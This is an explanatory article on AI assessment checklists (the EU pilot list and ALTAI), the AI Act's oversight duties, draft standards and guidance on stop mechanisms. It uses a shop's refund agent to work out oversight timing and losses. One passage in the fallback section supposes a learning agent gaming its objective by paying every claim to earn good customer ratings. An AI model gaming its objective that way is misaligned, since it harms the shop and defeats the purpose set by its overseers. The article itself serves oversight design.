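# Assessment checklists for AI practitioners: human oversight, detection and response, and stop mechanisms for autonomous AI systems

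## What do the checklists ask, and where do they come from?

An AI assessment checklist is a list of questions that the people who build, buy or run an AI system answer about it, ideally before they put it to use and again while it runs. Many of the questions concern data, privacy or fairness. Others concern control: who watches the system, when that person can step in, how anyone would notice a fault, and how to stop the system without causing fresh harm. The best-known set comes from an expert group that the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, created in 2018. The group issued a trial version (the "pilot list") in 2019 and a revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), in 2020.

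To illustrate the problem of control, suppose an online shop hands its refunds to an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps. This "refund agent" reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order, decides whether the claim is valid and sends the payment. It pays 2,000 refunds a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, or about 83 an hour. The average refund is €50, for a daily total of about €100,000. The shop can cancel a payment only within 30 minutes of sending it, so at any moment it can still cancel about 42 payments, worth roughly €2,100.

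Suppose a change to the order database makes goods that customers kept look like returns, and the agent starts to pay claims it should refuse. Nothing crashes, and customers who were wrongly paid have little reason to report it. Somebody at the shop still has to find out, and that person needs the authority and the technical means to halt the payments. They should also know how a halt will affect the honest customers still waiting in the queue. It helps to go through these questions beforehand, because a shop that first considers them during the fault will probably work out the answers too slowly.

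### The expert group and its timetable

The Commission created the High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, with 52 members from universities, companies, trade unions, consumer bodies and other civil society organisations. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), written by the group's former coordinator, gives the fullest account of its work. The Commission wanted two documents from the group, one of ethics guidelines and one of policy recommendations. Several governments and private bodies had already published ethical principles for AI, and the group's task was to turn such principles into steps that developers could carry out. According to Smuha, the members wanted to keep voluntary guidelines from becoming an "empty PR-exercise".

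The High-Level Expert Group on AI had about nine months and worked by consensus. Its first draft, *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), appeared on 18 December and set out ten requirements. Under the one titled "Governing AI autonomy", the group asked its earliest question about a stop button, which was whether the team had foreseen one for self-learning systems and for systems that make decisions autonomously. The group also asked who in the organisation was responsible for verifying that people could properly govern the system.

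The draft received more than 500 comments in an open consultation, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The final Guidelines, published on 8 April 2019, reduced the ten requirements to seven. Human agency and oversight came first and technical robustness and safety second. The other five were privacy and proper data handling, transparency, fairness towards a diverse public, the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability. The pilot list formed the third chapter and turned each requirement into questions.

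The High-Level Expert Group on AI did not regard that chapter as finished. In the draft, it had promised to work the list out for four uses of AI (medical diagnosis and treatment, autonomous driving, insurance premiums, and profiling in law enforcement), but it ran out of time. Smuha reports that the members remained sceptical about releasing the list by the deadline, and that they proposed a public trial because they thought a single list would not suit every kind of system. Any comparison of the two versions should therefore treat the 2019 wording as a first attempt, published to invite criticism.

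The trial ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. Participants could fill in an online survey, post their practices on a discussion platform called the European AI Alliance, or give an interview. The European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* reports that more than 350 stakeholders took part. A Commission white paper of February 2020 describes them as over 350 organisations that had tested the list and sent feedback. Fifty of the contributions were in-depth interviews with selected organisations, so most were presumably survey answers rather than close studies of a system in use.

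The European Commission concluded from the trial feedback that existing legislation in many economic sectors did not specifically cover human oversight, transparency or traceability, although it already reflected a number of the other requirements. In early 2020, a shop with a refund agent therefore had extensive data protection rules to follow for customer records, but might have found no specific legal rule on who should watch the payments.

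The High-Level Expert Group on AI's revised list appeared on 17 July 2020 as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. It is available as a document and as a prototype web tool, which has extra explanatory notes for many of the questions. Group members Joanna Goodey of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University helped revise the part on human agency and oversight.

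### Three kinds of oversight, and two kinds of system

ALTAI's oversight questions use three terms that the group had already used in the Guidelines. *Human-in-the-loop* means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. At the shop, a clerk could approve or refuse each refund before any money moves. *Human-on-the-loop* means that a person can intervene during the system's design and monitors the system in operation. A clerk might watch the payments on a screen. *Human-in-command* means that a person oversees the system's overall activity and decides when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all. A head of customer service who restricts the agent to small refunds, or withdraws it for the Christmas season, is in command even without reviewing individual payments.

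A system can have more than one of these at once, and they are not ranked from strict to lax. In the glossary to ALTAI, the High-Level Expert Group on AI says that intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". It adds that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more extensive testing and stricter governance it needs.

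The definition of human-on-the-loop covers intervention during design and monitoring during operation, but it does not mention intervention during operation. A clerk who could watch the refund agent but not intervene would meet the definition as written. The separate question about a stop button closes this gap in practice if the clerk is allowed to press it.

The group's terms for the systems themselves also need care. ALTAI's glossary defines an *autonomous* system as one that performs tasks with a high degree of autonomy, "that is, without external influence". The refund agent fits well enough, since nobody approves its payments. In its glossary, the High-Level Expert Group on AI defines *self-learning* as finding patterns in training data without supervision. Almost any large language model would meet that definition, including one that never changes after its release. For oversight,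 the term is best understood as describing a system that keeps changing its behaviour from data after deployment. That is the worrying case, because a system the overseer learned to watch in March may behave differently in June. The group calls this kind of change "online continual learning" and asks about it under technical robustness. A team that ticks "self-learning or autonomous" on the oversight page would do well to write down which sense it means.

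### The oversight questions side by side

The table compares the two lists' questions on human oversight. An *overseer* is the person assigned to watch an AI system and step in when needed. An *intervention point* is a moment when a person can approve, change, undo or halt what the system does. A *detection and response mechanism* is a way to notice harmful behaviour, along with the steps prepared for responding to it. A *stop mechanism* is a button, command or procedure that halts the system fully or in part, or passes its task to a person.

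| Matter | Pilot list, April 2019 | ALTAI, July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of human control | Has the team considered the appropriate level of human control for this system and use, and can it describe that level? | Which of these apply: self-learning or autonomous system; human-in-the-loop; human-on-the-loop; human-in-command? |
| Overseer | Who is the "human in control"? | No question |
| Intervention points | What are the moments or tools for human intervention? | No question |
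| Training | No question | Have the overseers had specific training in how to exercise oversight? |
| Detection and response | Which mechanisms has the team established to assess whether something could go wrong? | Has the team established any mechanisms for undesirable adverse effects on the end-user or subject? |
| Stop mechanism | Is there a stop button or procedure for a safe abort? Does it abort the process entirely, abort it in part, or delegate control to a human? | Is there a stop button or procedure for a safe abort? |
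| Self-learning or autonomous systems | Has the team put more specific mechanisms of control and oversight in place? | Has the team taken specific oversight and control measures to reflect the system's nature? |
| Audit | Has the team taken measures to enable audit and to remedy problems with the system's autonomy? | No question here; audit comes under accountability |

The clearest improvement is the question about training. The pilot list included a question about who was in control, but none about whether that person had learned how to do the job. The choice of oversight types is a smaller improvement. It gives people from different departments the same terms and allows several answers, so the shop can record both a clerk on the loop and a manager in command. It also makes the team face early on that its system is autonomous.

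ALTAI also improves on the pilot list by asking about detection and the stop button separately, so that both questions apply to every system. The pilot list placed them under the question about self-learning or autonomous systems, so, read literally, they covered only those systems. The 2018 draft had also tied the stop button to those two kinds. The broader scope is useful because even a simple program that ranks refund claims for a clerk can go wrong, and its users may need to switch it off.

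But other questions disappeared, so a team can now record human-in-command without naming a human. The question about training makes up for this slightly, since a team can't truthfully report that its overseers have been trained without some idea of who they are. Still, "the customer service department" would be enough of an idea, and that doesn't identify who is monitoring the system at a given hour.

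The loss of the "moments or tools" matters most for systems with a human on the loop. The intervention point follows from the definition when a person can intervene in every decision cycle, but when a person only monitors the system, the team has to find out when an intervention would still have an effect. For the refund agent, that is the 30 minutes in which the shop can cancel a payment. This is arguably the most important fact about overseeing this system, and a team could complete the oversight part of ALTAI without discovering it.

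The shop's abort options affect customers quite differently. A full stop ends all refunds, including the correct ones. A partial stop might hold back payments while the agent keeps answering messages. Delegation sends the staff about 83 claims an hour. Under the pilot list, the team had to choose one. ALTAI asks about a procedure "to safely abort an operation when needed", and it is unclear whether the "operation" is one payment or the whole agent.

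Smaller wording changes have a similar effect. "Which detection and response mechanisms" became "any", so a team can answer yes or no instead of describing the mechanisms. The scope also narrowed, from whether something could go wrong in 2019 to adverse effects on the end-user or "subject" in 2020. "Subject" is ALTAI's word for a person or group of persons whom the system affects. If the refund agent pays out too much, the customers benefit and the shop is the first to be harmed. One can stretch "subject" to cover the shop's owners, but a team that reads the question quickly will think about customers whose refunds never arrived and overlook the overpayments, which are the more expensive fault.

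The shop could answer ALTAI's whole subsection on oversight with "autonomous, human-on-the-loop, yes, yes, yes, yes". Every word of that might be true, and a reader would learn almost nothing from it. The older questions could get empty answers too, but a question that begins with "who" or "which" is harder to answer emptily, and trying to answer it can reveal a gap. If the answer to the "who" question is a clerk who works from nine to five, the shop learns that about 1,300 payments go out unwatched between one working day and the next.

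The High-Level Expert Group on AI states that the trial directly informed its revisions, but it does not explain in ALTAI why it dropped any particular question.

### Fallback plans and other questions about failure

The group put several questions about faults, including those on fallback plans, under technical robustness and safety, so a team that completes only the oversight section will miss them. A fallback plan sets out how the work gets done after a stop mechanism halts the system, or how the system keeps running in a reduced form.

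This part goes back to the 2018 draft, in which the High-Level Expert Group on AI asked teams to consider the impact if the system gave wrong results, became unavailable, or gave results that society would not accept, such as biased ones. If the impact was unacceptable, the team was to say whether it had defined thresholds that would trigger a fallback plan, and whether it had tested that plan. The pilot list kept both questions. A threshold for the refund agent might be a number of refunds per hour above which payments pause until a person has looked at them. If the team sets that number in advance, nobody has to argue at the time about whether the figures look bad enough.

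ALTAI covers most of this in one question about "tested failsafe fallback plans to address AI system errors of whatever origin" and governance procedures to trigger them. "Of whatever origin" is broader than the old list of failures and probably better, because the shop's trouble began in its order database, not in the agent. The wording no longer mentions thresholds. A team can include them under "governance procedures", but it has to think of them itself.

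Nearby, the High-Level Expert Group on AI put other questions that a team with an autonomous system should not skip:

- Is there a procedure for results with a low confidence score, meaning results that the system itself rates as uncertain? The refund agent could pass such claims to a clerk, which creates an intervention point exactly where one is useful.
- Is there a well-defined process for monitoring whether the system meets its intended goals?
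- Has the team planned for faults by means of a duplicate or parallel system, which may be a conventional one?
- If the system learns continually, has the team considered that it might find "novel or unusual methods to score well on its objective function"? An agent that learned from customer ratings could discover that paying every claim earns excellent ratings.

Two more questions are less directly related. Under human agency, the team must say whether end-users might rely on the system too much and what procedures it has to prevent that. The other question, under accountability, is about a process for suppliers, users, workers and other outsiders to report risks. For the shop, this second question is closer to detection than its place in the list suggests, since an attentive warehouse worker may well notice, before any dashboard shows it, that refunds are going out for goods that never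 came back.

### What a completed list can and cannot establish

Both lists are voluntary self-assessments. The team that built or bought the system answers the questions, and nobody outside checks the answers unless the organisation arranges it. The High-Level Expert Group on AI recommends a mixed group of developers, data scientists, procurement officers, lawyers, managers and the front-line staff who will work with the system. At the shop, the front-line staff are the clerks, who know what a false claim looks like. The Expert Group also advises assessing the system's effects on fundamental rights before using ALTAI.

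The questions are general by design, and the group expected organisations to adapt them by using the elements that fit their systems and adding others. The shop with the refund agent can therefore use ALTAI and put back the questions about the overseer, the intervention points and the type of abort. Another shop can leave out any question it would find awkward to answer. The group warned in its 2018 draft that such a list can never be exhaustive and that trustworthy AI "is not about ticking boxes", but it had no power to inspect anyone's answers.

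A completed list also does not prove that a system meets the standard behind it. In a disclaimer at the front of ALTAI, the High-Level Expert Group on AI does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list complies with the seven requirements, and its members refuse all liability for damage caused by relying on the results. A completed list is even weaker evidence that a system is legal. The group held that trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust, but it offered guidance only on the last two. The European Commission says that the Guidelines contain no legal advice on compliance and that neither they nor the list create legal rights or obligations towards third parties. A shop that answered every question well in 2020 had therefore not shown that its refund agent was legal. Using the list was also voluntary, and binding duties of human oversight for some AI systems came only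 later, with the EU's AI Act.

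## Are organisations obliged to answer these questions?

The checklists are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on many of the same issues. Those duties apply only to the organisations responsible for certain "high-risk" systems, and not before December 2027. They will probably never apply to a shop that uses an ordinary AI agent to handle refunds.

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, a year after ALTAI appeared, and the final text was published in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front, mentions the expert group's 2019 Guidelines. The Act's legal requirements also cover the stop button, trained overseers and over-reliance on machines, all of which appear in ALTAI.

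The Act divides the obligations between the *provider*, the organisation that places an AI system on the market, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. Roughly, the provider must build a system that people can oversee, and the deployer must assign people to oversee it. If the shop buys its refund agent from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the shop is the deployer. A shop that builds its own agent takes on both roles.

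### Article 14: what the provider must build

Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use (paragraph 1, version of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page).

The article's aim, stated in paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. That does not include the deployer's financial losses, so the overpayments in the example would not be covered even if the refund agent were high-risk. The aim would apply to an agent that refused refunds to customers with foreign names.

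Paragraph 3 ties the measures to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as a cap on hourly payments, or identify one for the deployer to carry out, such as requiring somebody to be on shift at night. The provider can also do both.

The core is paragraph 4. The provider must supply the system in such a way that its overseers can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

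- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever tools are available;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

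The last power goes further than ALTAI's question about a procedure to "safely abort an operation". A *safe state* is a condition in which the halted system causes no further unacceptable harm, so the provider has to consider what happens after someone presses the button. For the refund agent, this might mean that no new payments go out and every open claim stays in a queue where staff can find it. A switch that stopped the program but lost the claims would probably not qualify.

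The wording of Article 14 leaves a provider room for argument. The overseer must be able to intervene *or* interrupt, and only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. A firm could perhaps claim that its system needs no stop button because the overseer can override each result. The article also covers what overseers are able to do but contains no rule on when they must do it.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. The double check is not required in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

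### Article 26: what the deployer must supply

ALTAI dropped the pilot list's question about the "human in control", but Article 26 covers the same point as an obligation. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority is the demanding requirement. A clerk who notices the false refunds but has to reach a manager before pausing payments doesn't have it.

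Some firms seem to treat this as paperwork. According to an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams asked for proof of oversight point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. The chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether anyone on it can read the refund agent's output or has permission to stop it.

Article 26 sets no staffing numbers or hours, and deployers remain free to organise their own resources. However, they must take measures to ensure that they follow the provider's instructions for use, which can narrow that freedom. If the instructions call for someone to watch the system around the clock, a deployer that assigns an overseer only during office hours breaches its duty. Much of what the law requires of a particular deployer will therefore depend on the provider's instructions.

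The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must report such risks and incidents, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and deployers must tell people when such a system makes or assists decisions about them. The duty to suspend use is arguably the most practical one in the article, but none of ALTAI's oversight questions covers suspension by the deployer.

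### When the duties begin

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' notice *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, a delay of sixteen months, and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products, a delay of a year. One reason for the delays was that the technical standards were not ready.

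The rules are more lenient for systems already in use. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that a stand-alone system placed on the EU market before 2 December 2027 comes under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A bank that buys credit-scoring software in November 2027 and does not change its design could presumably run it for years without an Article 14 stop mechanism. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they are modified.

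### Which systems are high-risk, and is the refund agent one of them?

An AI system can count as high-risk through a product or through a listed use. The product route covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. The Omnibus narrowed this route. According to Orrick, AI that only assists users, improves performance or makes automation more convenient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Omnibus also reduced the AI Act obligations for AI in machinery.

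Annex III of the Act lists the uses under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed under each heading count. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive, so an unlisted use doesn't count until the Commission adds it. The draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

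Essential services is the closest category to the refund agent. Under that heading, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists decisions on public benefits, credit scoring, risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and the handling of emergency calls. It does not list refunds from a private shop. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance also excludes systems that check whether a health insurance claim is valid and how much to pay, and systems that handle complaints after a loan decision, provided they don't assess creditworthiness. If a system that decides on health insurance claims is excluded, an agent that decides on a €50 refund for shoes surely is too.

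It can still be hard to tell whether a system is high-risk. The IAPP article groups software that routes insurance claims with software that ranks job applicants, and contrasts both with a simple staff chatbot, whereas the Commission's example places health insurance claims outside the relevant high-risk category. Either way, an organisation should follow the article's advice to keep an approved note explaining why its system is or is not high-risk, since calling it "just a chatbot" does not settle the legal question.

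Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and having a person make the final decision does not change that. For example, a system that recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit is high-risk even though a case handler reviews the recommendation. Systems that pose no significant risk are exempt, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task such as translating an application. The way people work with the system can help to show that its task is narrow, but adding a human reviewer is not enough by itself. Systems that profile people cannot use the exemption.

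Whether the law classes a system as high-risk therefore doesn't depend on how hard the system is to oversee. The benefits system is high-risk even though a person is involved in every decision, while the refund agent is not, although it sends a payment every 43 seconds without anyone approving it. This makes sense for a law about health, safety and fundamental rights, because losing unemployment benefit can ruin someone and a wrong refund rarely does. But a team can't conclude that its system needs little oversight just because it isn't high-risk.

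Small changes could make the agent high-risk. If the shop let it decide which customers may pay in instalments by estimating whether they can afford to, the agent would be doing credit scoring. If the agent passed difficult claims to particular clerks based on their past behaviour, it would also be high-risk, because Annex III lists the allocation of tasks to workers based on individual behaviour. Moving the new function into a separate module would not help, because the Commission would treat linked components and agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together.

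In both cases the shop could also become liable as a provider. The European Commission warns in the general part of its draft that a deployer takes on the provider's obligations if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The shop would then have to meet Article 14 itself. If a seller markets its agent as suitable for almost any task, the agent's intended purpose may include high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service won't help if the advertising promotes them.

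### The draft European standard

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, but does not specify how fast an overseer should be able to react or how to document it. The EU leaves such detail to *harmonised standards*, technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider who follows one can gain a *presumption of conformity*. According to the European Commission, this means that if a system complies with a harmonised standard referenced in the Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements, and the burden of disproving this falls on them. A provider without such a standard has to show compliance from the text of the Act.

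A standard creates the presumption only once the Commission has put its reference in the Official Journal. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC first publish the standard. The Commission then checks its substance against the Act and publishes the reference only if it is satisfied.

The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards institute, published it on 7 August 2026 for a public enquiry that ran until 7 October. As late as December 2025, a guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), referred to a single draft covering logging, transparency and human oversight. The scope statement in *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the British standards body BSI, describes prEN 18229-3 as mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

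DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists "Reaction timeframe", "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" and "Overload and conflict" under risk management in its table of contents. ALTAI has no oversight question on any of these, and all three matter at the shop. The clerk has 30 minutes to cancel a payment, cannot realistically study a new claim every 43 seconds, and may have other work to do when an alarm sounds.

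The drafters sort oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In the ordinary sense of those words, the shop could check a sample of yesterday's refunds each morning, call a clerk when refunds pass a set number per hour, or have someone watch the payments throughout the day. The morning check would find the database fault, but too late to cancel most of the payments. ALTAI's terms describe a person's position in relation to the system, but it is often more useful to know when the person looks, which these categories describe.

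There are also headings for four functions that let a person intervene. They match the powers in Article 14 closely:

- *Disregard*: a clerk could ignore the agent's verdict on a claim and decide independently.
- *Override*: a clerk could replace the agent's refusal with a payment.
- *Reverse*: a clerk could cancel a payment that the agent has just sent.
- *Safe state transition*: a clerk could halt the agent in an orderly way.

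The examples come from the shop, and the standard may define the functions more narrowly. Other headings cover testing for automation bias, training material for overseers, and limits on the remaining risk when a provider relies on measures the deployer must carry out.

The draft could become a finished standard fairly quickly. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for AI standards that allows the two bodies to skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well and leave the comments for the next version. If they use it here, the first edition may keep flaws that reviewers have already pointed out. They have reason to hurry because they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By 21 October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and were still developing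 the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. Providers therefore cannot yet rely on prEN 18229-3 for a presumption of conformity.

### Guidance for systems outside the Act's duties

Because the refund agent is not high-risk, voluntary guidance matters more to the shop than the Act does. The global standards bodies ISO and IEC have drafted *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 42105, 2025), which applies to organisations of every type and to the whole life of a system. The ballot on the draft opened on 24 November 2025, and the public enquiry in Germany ended on 16 February 2026.

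ISO/IEC 42105 extends TS 8200, an earlier technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. TS 8200 covers engineering questions: whether people can observe a system's state, how the system moves between states, and how control passes between the system and a person. This is useful for handovers, in which the system transfers a task to a person. But an ISO document brings no presumption of conformity unless the European bodies adopt it as a harmonised standard and the Commission accepts it.

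The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Under its item Manage 2.4, organisations should have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. Organisations should also assign responsibility for doing so and make sure that people understand it. This fits the shop better than Article 14 does, because paying for goods that customers kept is inconsistent with the agent's intended use, whether or not it endangers anybody's rights.

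Singapore's framework is the only one of these written specifically for AI agents. The government launched it on 22 January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a release from its digital ministry, MDDI. The law firm CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a guide to best practice. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* summarises its four parts: assess risks and limit the agent's powers, keep humans accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and give end-users information and training. According to Fintech News Singapore, the framework covers agents that make payments, and the risk that people over-trust a system because it has been reliable in the past.

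The checklists' oversight questions include little about limiting an agent's powers beforehand, though this may be the cheapest protection the shop has. For example, a cap of 100 refunds an hour would limit the money lost if a fault occurred at three in the morning, before a clerk arrived.

### The checklist questions and their counterparts

The table matches the main questions in the two checklists with the closest provisions, headings or items in other texts. A match means only that the texts address the same subject, so a team that meets one has not necessarily met the others. ISO/IEC 42105 has no entries of its own because it concerns human oversight as a whole.

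| Checklist question | AI Act | Headings in prEN 18229-3 | Voluntary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of human control | Art. 14(3): measures in proportion to risk, autonomy and context | The three categories of measure | Singapore: limits on the agent's powers |
| Overseer | Art. 26(2): competent, trained, authorised and supported people | Review of oversight assignments | NIST: assigned responsibilities; Singapore: human accountability |
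| Intervention points | Art. 14(4)(d): disregard, override, reverse | Reaction timeframe; Disregard; Override; Reverse | Singapore: critical points; TS 8200: transfer of control |
| Training | Art. 26(2) | Training material for designated persons | Singapore: training for end-users |
| Over-reliance | Art. 14(4)(b) | Awareness of automation bias; Testing for automation bias | Singapore: automation bias |
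| Detection and response | Art. 14(4)(a): spotting anomalies; Art. 26(5): monitoring and suspension | Alert-triggered intervention measures; Continuous monitoring measures | Singapore: technical controls; TS 8200: observing the system's state |
| Stop mechanism | Art. 14(4)(e): "stop" button or similar, safe state | Safe state transition | NIST: disengage or deactivate |
| Fallback plan | None in Art. 14 or 26 | None | TS 8200: transfer of control, in part |
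| Self-learning or autonomous systems | Art. 14(3), for autonomy only | None on self-learning | Singapore: the whole framework, for agents |
| Audit | Art. 26(6): logs for at least six months | Technical documentation | None among the items described above |

The weakest row is the one on fallback plans, because the Act, like ALTAI, deals with robustness separately from oversight.

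## How closely must a person be involved, and when can they step in?

Neither ALTAI nor Article 14 of the AI Act provides a method for deciding how much human involvement is enough. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* advises organisations to decide this separately for each system, even when two systems are technically similar. That is better than a single company-wide policy, but for an AI agent it makes more sense to decide for each action, because one agent's actions can carry very different risks. The refund agent, for example, reads complaints, which can hardly hurt anyone, and a few seconds later it sends money.

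### Rating each action

A team can list everything the system does and rate each action on three criteria. *Severity* is the harm that a wrong action causes, including the total harm if the system repeats the mistake. *Reversibility* is whether anyone can undo the action, and until when. *Speed* is how often the system acts and how soon the harm becomes permanent. The team then chooses whether a person approves the action beforehand, monitors the system live and can interrupt it, or reviews the action later.

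Recent guidance on agents often considers how severe and how reversible an action's effects are. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, says the need for real-time failure detection depends on the stakes of an action, its reversibility and what the agent's design lets it do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds other criteria, including confidence and novelty, so an agent should also ask when it is unsure what the user meant or when it does something for the first time in that setting. Speed gets less attention, but IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the current version of Singapore's framework, warns that agents can act too fast for anyone to catch an unauthorised action before it causes harm.

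IMDA also describes a similar method used by Dayos, an automation firm in Singapore. Dayos scored every type of internal IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, subject to a biweekly audit of a sample. For another 30%, such as diagnosing a failed connection between two systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The remaining 10%, which include security changes, are left entirely to people.

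To rate the refund agent's actions, the shop needs to know how its refunds vary in size. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 daily refunds are above €100 and average €250. These make up half of the €100,000 refunded each day, and the other 1,800 average about €28.

| Action | Severity if wrong | Can the shop undo it? | Speed | Involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a complaint, look up the order | Low | Nothing to undo | Constant, with little harm to spread | Later review of logs |
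| Reply to a customer | Usually low | No, but staff can send a correction | Constant | Later review of a sample |
| Refuse a claim | Moderate: an honest customer goes without money | Yes, by paying later | Harm builds up over days | Later review, within days |
| Pay up to €100 | Low singly, high in bulk | For 30 minutes | 75 an hour | Live monitoring |
| Pay more than €100 | High | For 30 minutes | About 8 an hour | Approval beforehand |

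The two kinds of payment are equally reversible, but they are treated differently because a mistake in the second kind costs nine times as much on average, and because a person can keep up with eight requests an hour.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose a simpler scheme. They assess the risk of an AI system as a whole and match it to human-in-command, human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop oversight, with the last reserved for low-risk systems. This may be enough for a hospital that buys one narrow tool. But applying a single level of oversight to the refund agent would either require a clerk to approve every reply or let large payments go out unapproved.

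### The timing test

Reversibility sets a deadline for the overseer. Oversight prevents lasting harm only if

detection time + decision time + action time < time until the harm becomes irreversible.

The left side is the *reaction time*, counted from the start of the fault. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes real-time oversight as a window in which a person can still intervene before an output takes effect. It adds that in unforeseen situations, human judgement helps only if the person has sufficient time to react. The shop can calculate how much time is sufficient.

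Suppose the order database fails at one in the morning, and every refund after that is wrong. The agent pays out €4,167 an hour. If a night clerk gets an alarm after ten minutes, spends five minutes working out the problem and needs two more to stop the agent and cancel its payments, the reaction time is 17 minutes. In that time the agent makes about 24 payments, worth roughly €1,180 in total. The oldest is 17 minutes old, so the clerk can cancel all of them and the shop loses nothing.

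Without a night clerk, nobody notices the fault until nine, eight hours after it starts. The shop can recover only the last half-hour of payments, so it loses 7.5 × €4,167, or €31,250. For any reaction time over half an hour, the loss is the amount wrongly paid per hour × (reaction time in hours − 0.5).

By this formula, a partial fault can also cost as much as a total one. If only one payment in ten is wrong, the loss builds up at €417 an hour, but the totals on the clerk's screen look almost normal. If nobody notices for three days, the fault costs about €29,800.

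Action time is easy to underestimate. The 17-minute figure is based on the clerk cancelling every open payment with one command. If the clerk has to open each payment separately and spend two minutes on it, 24 cancellations take 48 minutes, and some payments will pass the half-hour mark before the clerk reaches them. The shop should therefore time the whole procedure with a real clerk, not just how quickly the alarm sounds.

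The shop can meet the test by reacting faster or by giving itself more time to react. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a framework for agents that operate a computer, recommends that agents prefer reversible actions, such as preparing drafts or carrying out a task in stages. The refund agent could approve claims overnight but hold the money until a clerk releases it in the morning. About 1,300 customers would wait some hours longer for their refunds, but a fault at one in the morning would cost the shop nothing if the clerk noticed it before releasing the payments. A once-a-day check at any other hour would need a hold of more than 24 hours, because a fault might begin just after the previous check.

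The test also gives a rule for choosing between the forms of involvement. If harm is immediately permanent, no monitor can react in time, so the team needs to require approval beforehand or limit what the system can do. Monitoring is suitable if the harm stays reversible for longer than an attentive person takes to react, and later review is suitable if it stays reversible for longer than the gap between reviews. By this rule, Dayos's treatment of password resets as fully reversible looks doubtful. The reset itself is easy to undo, but an impostor who requested it will probably have copied the account's contents before the next biweekly audit.

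Passing the test doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the fault. It only establishes that noticing would still help.

### What approval costs

Requiring approval before an action always passes the timing test, because the action waits for the person. Why, then, shouldn't the shop require it for every action?

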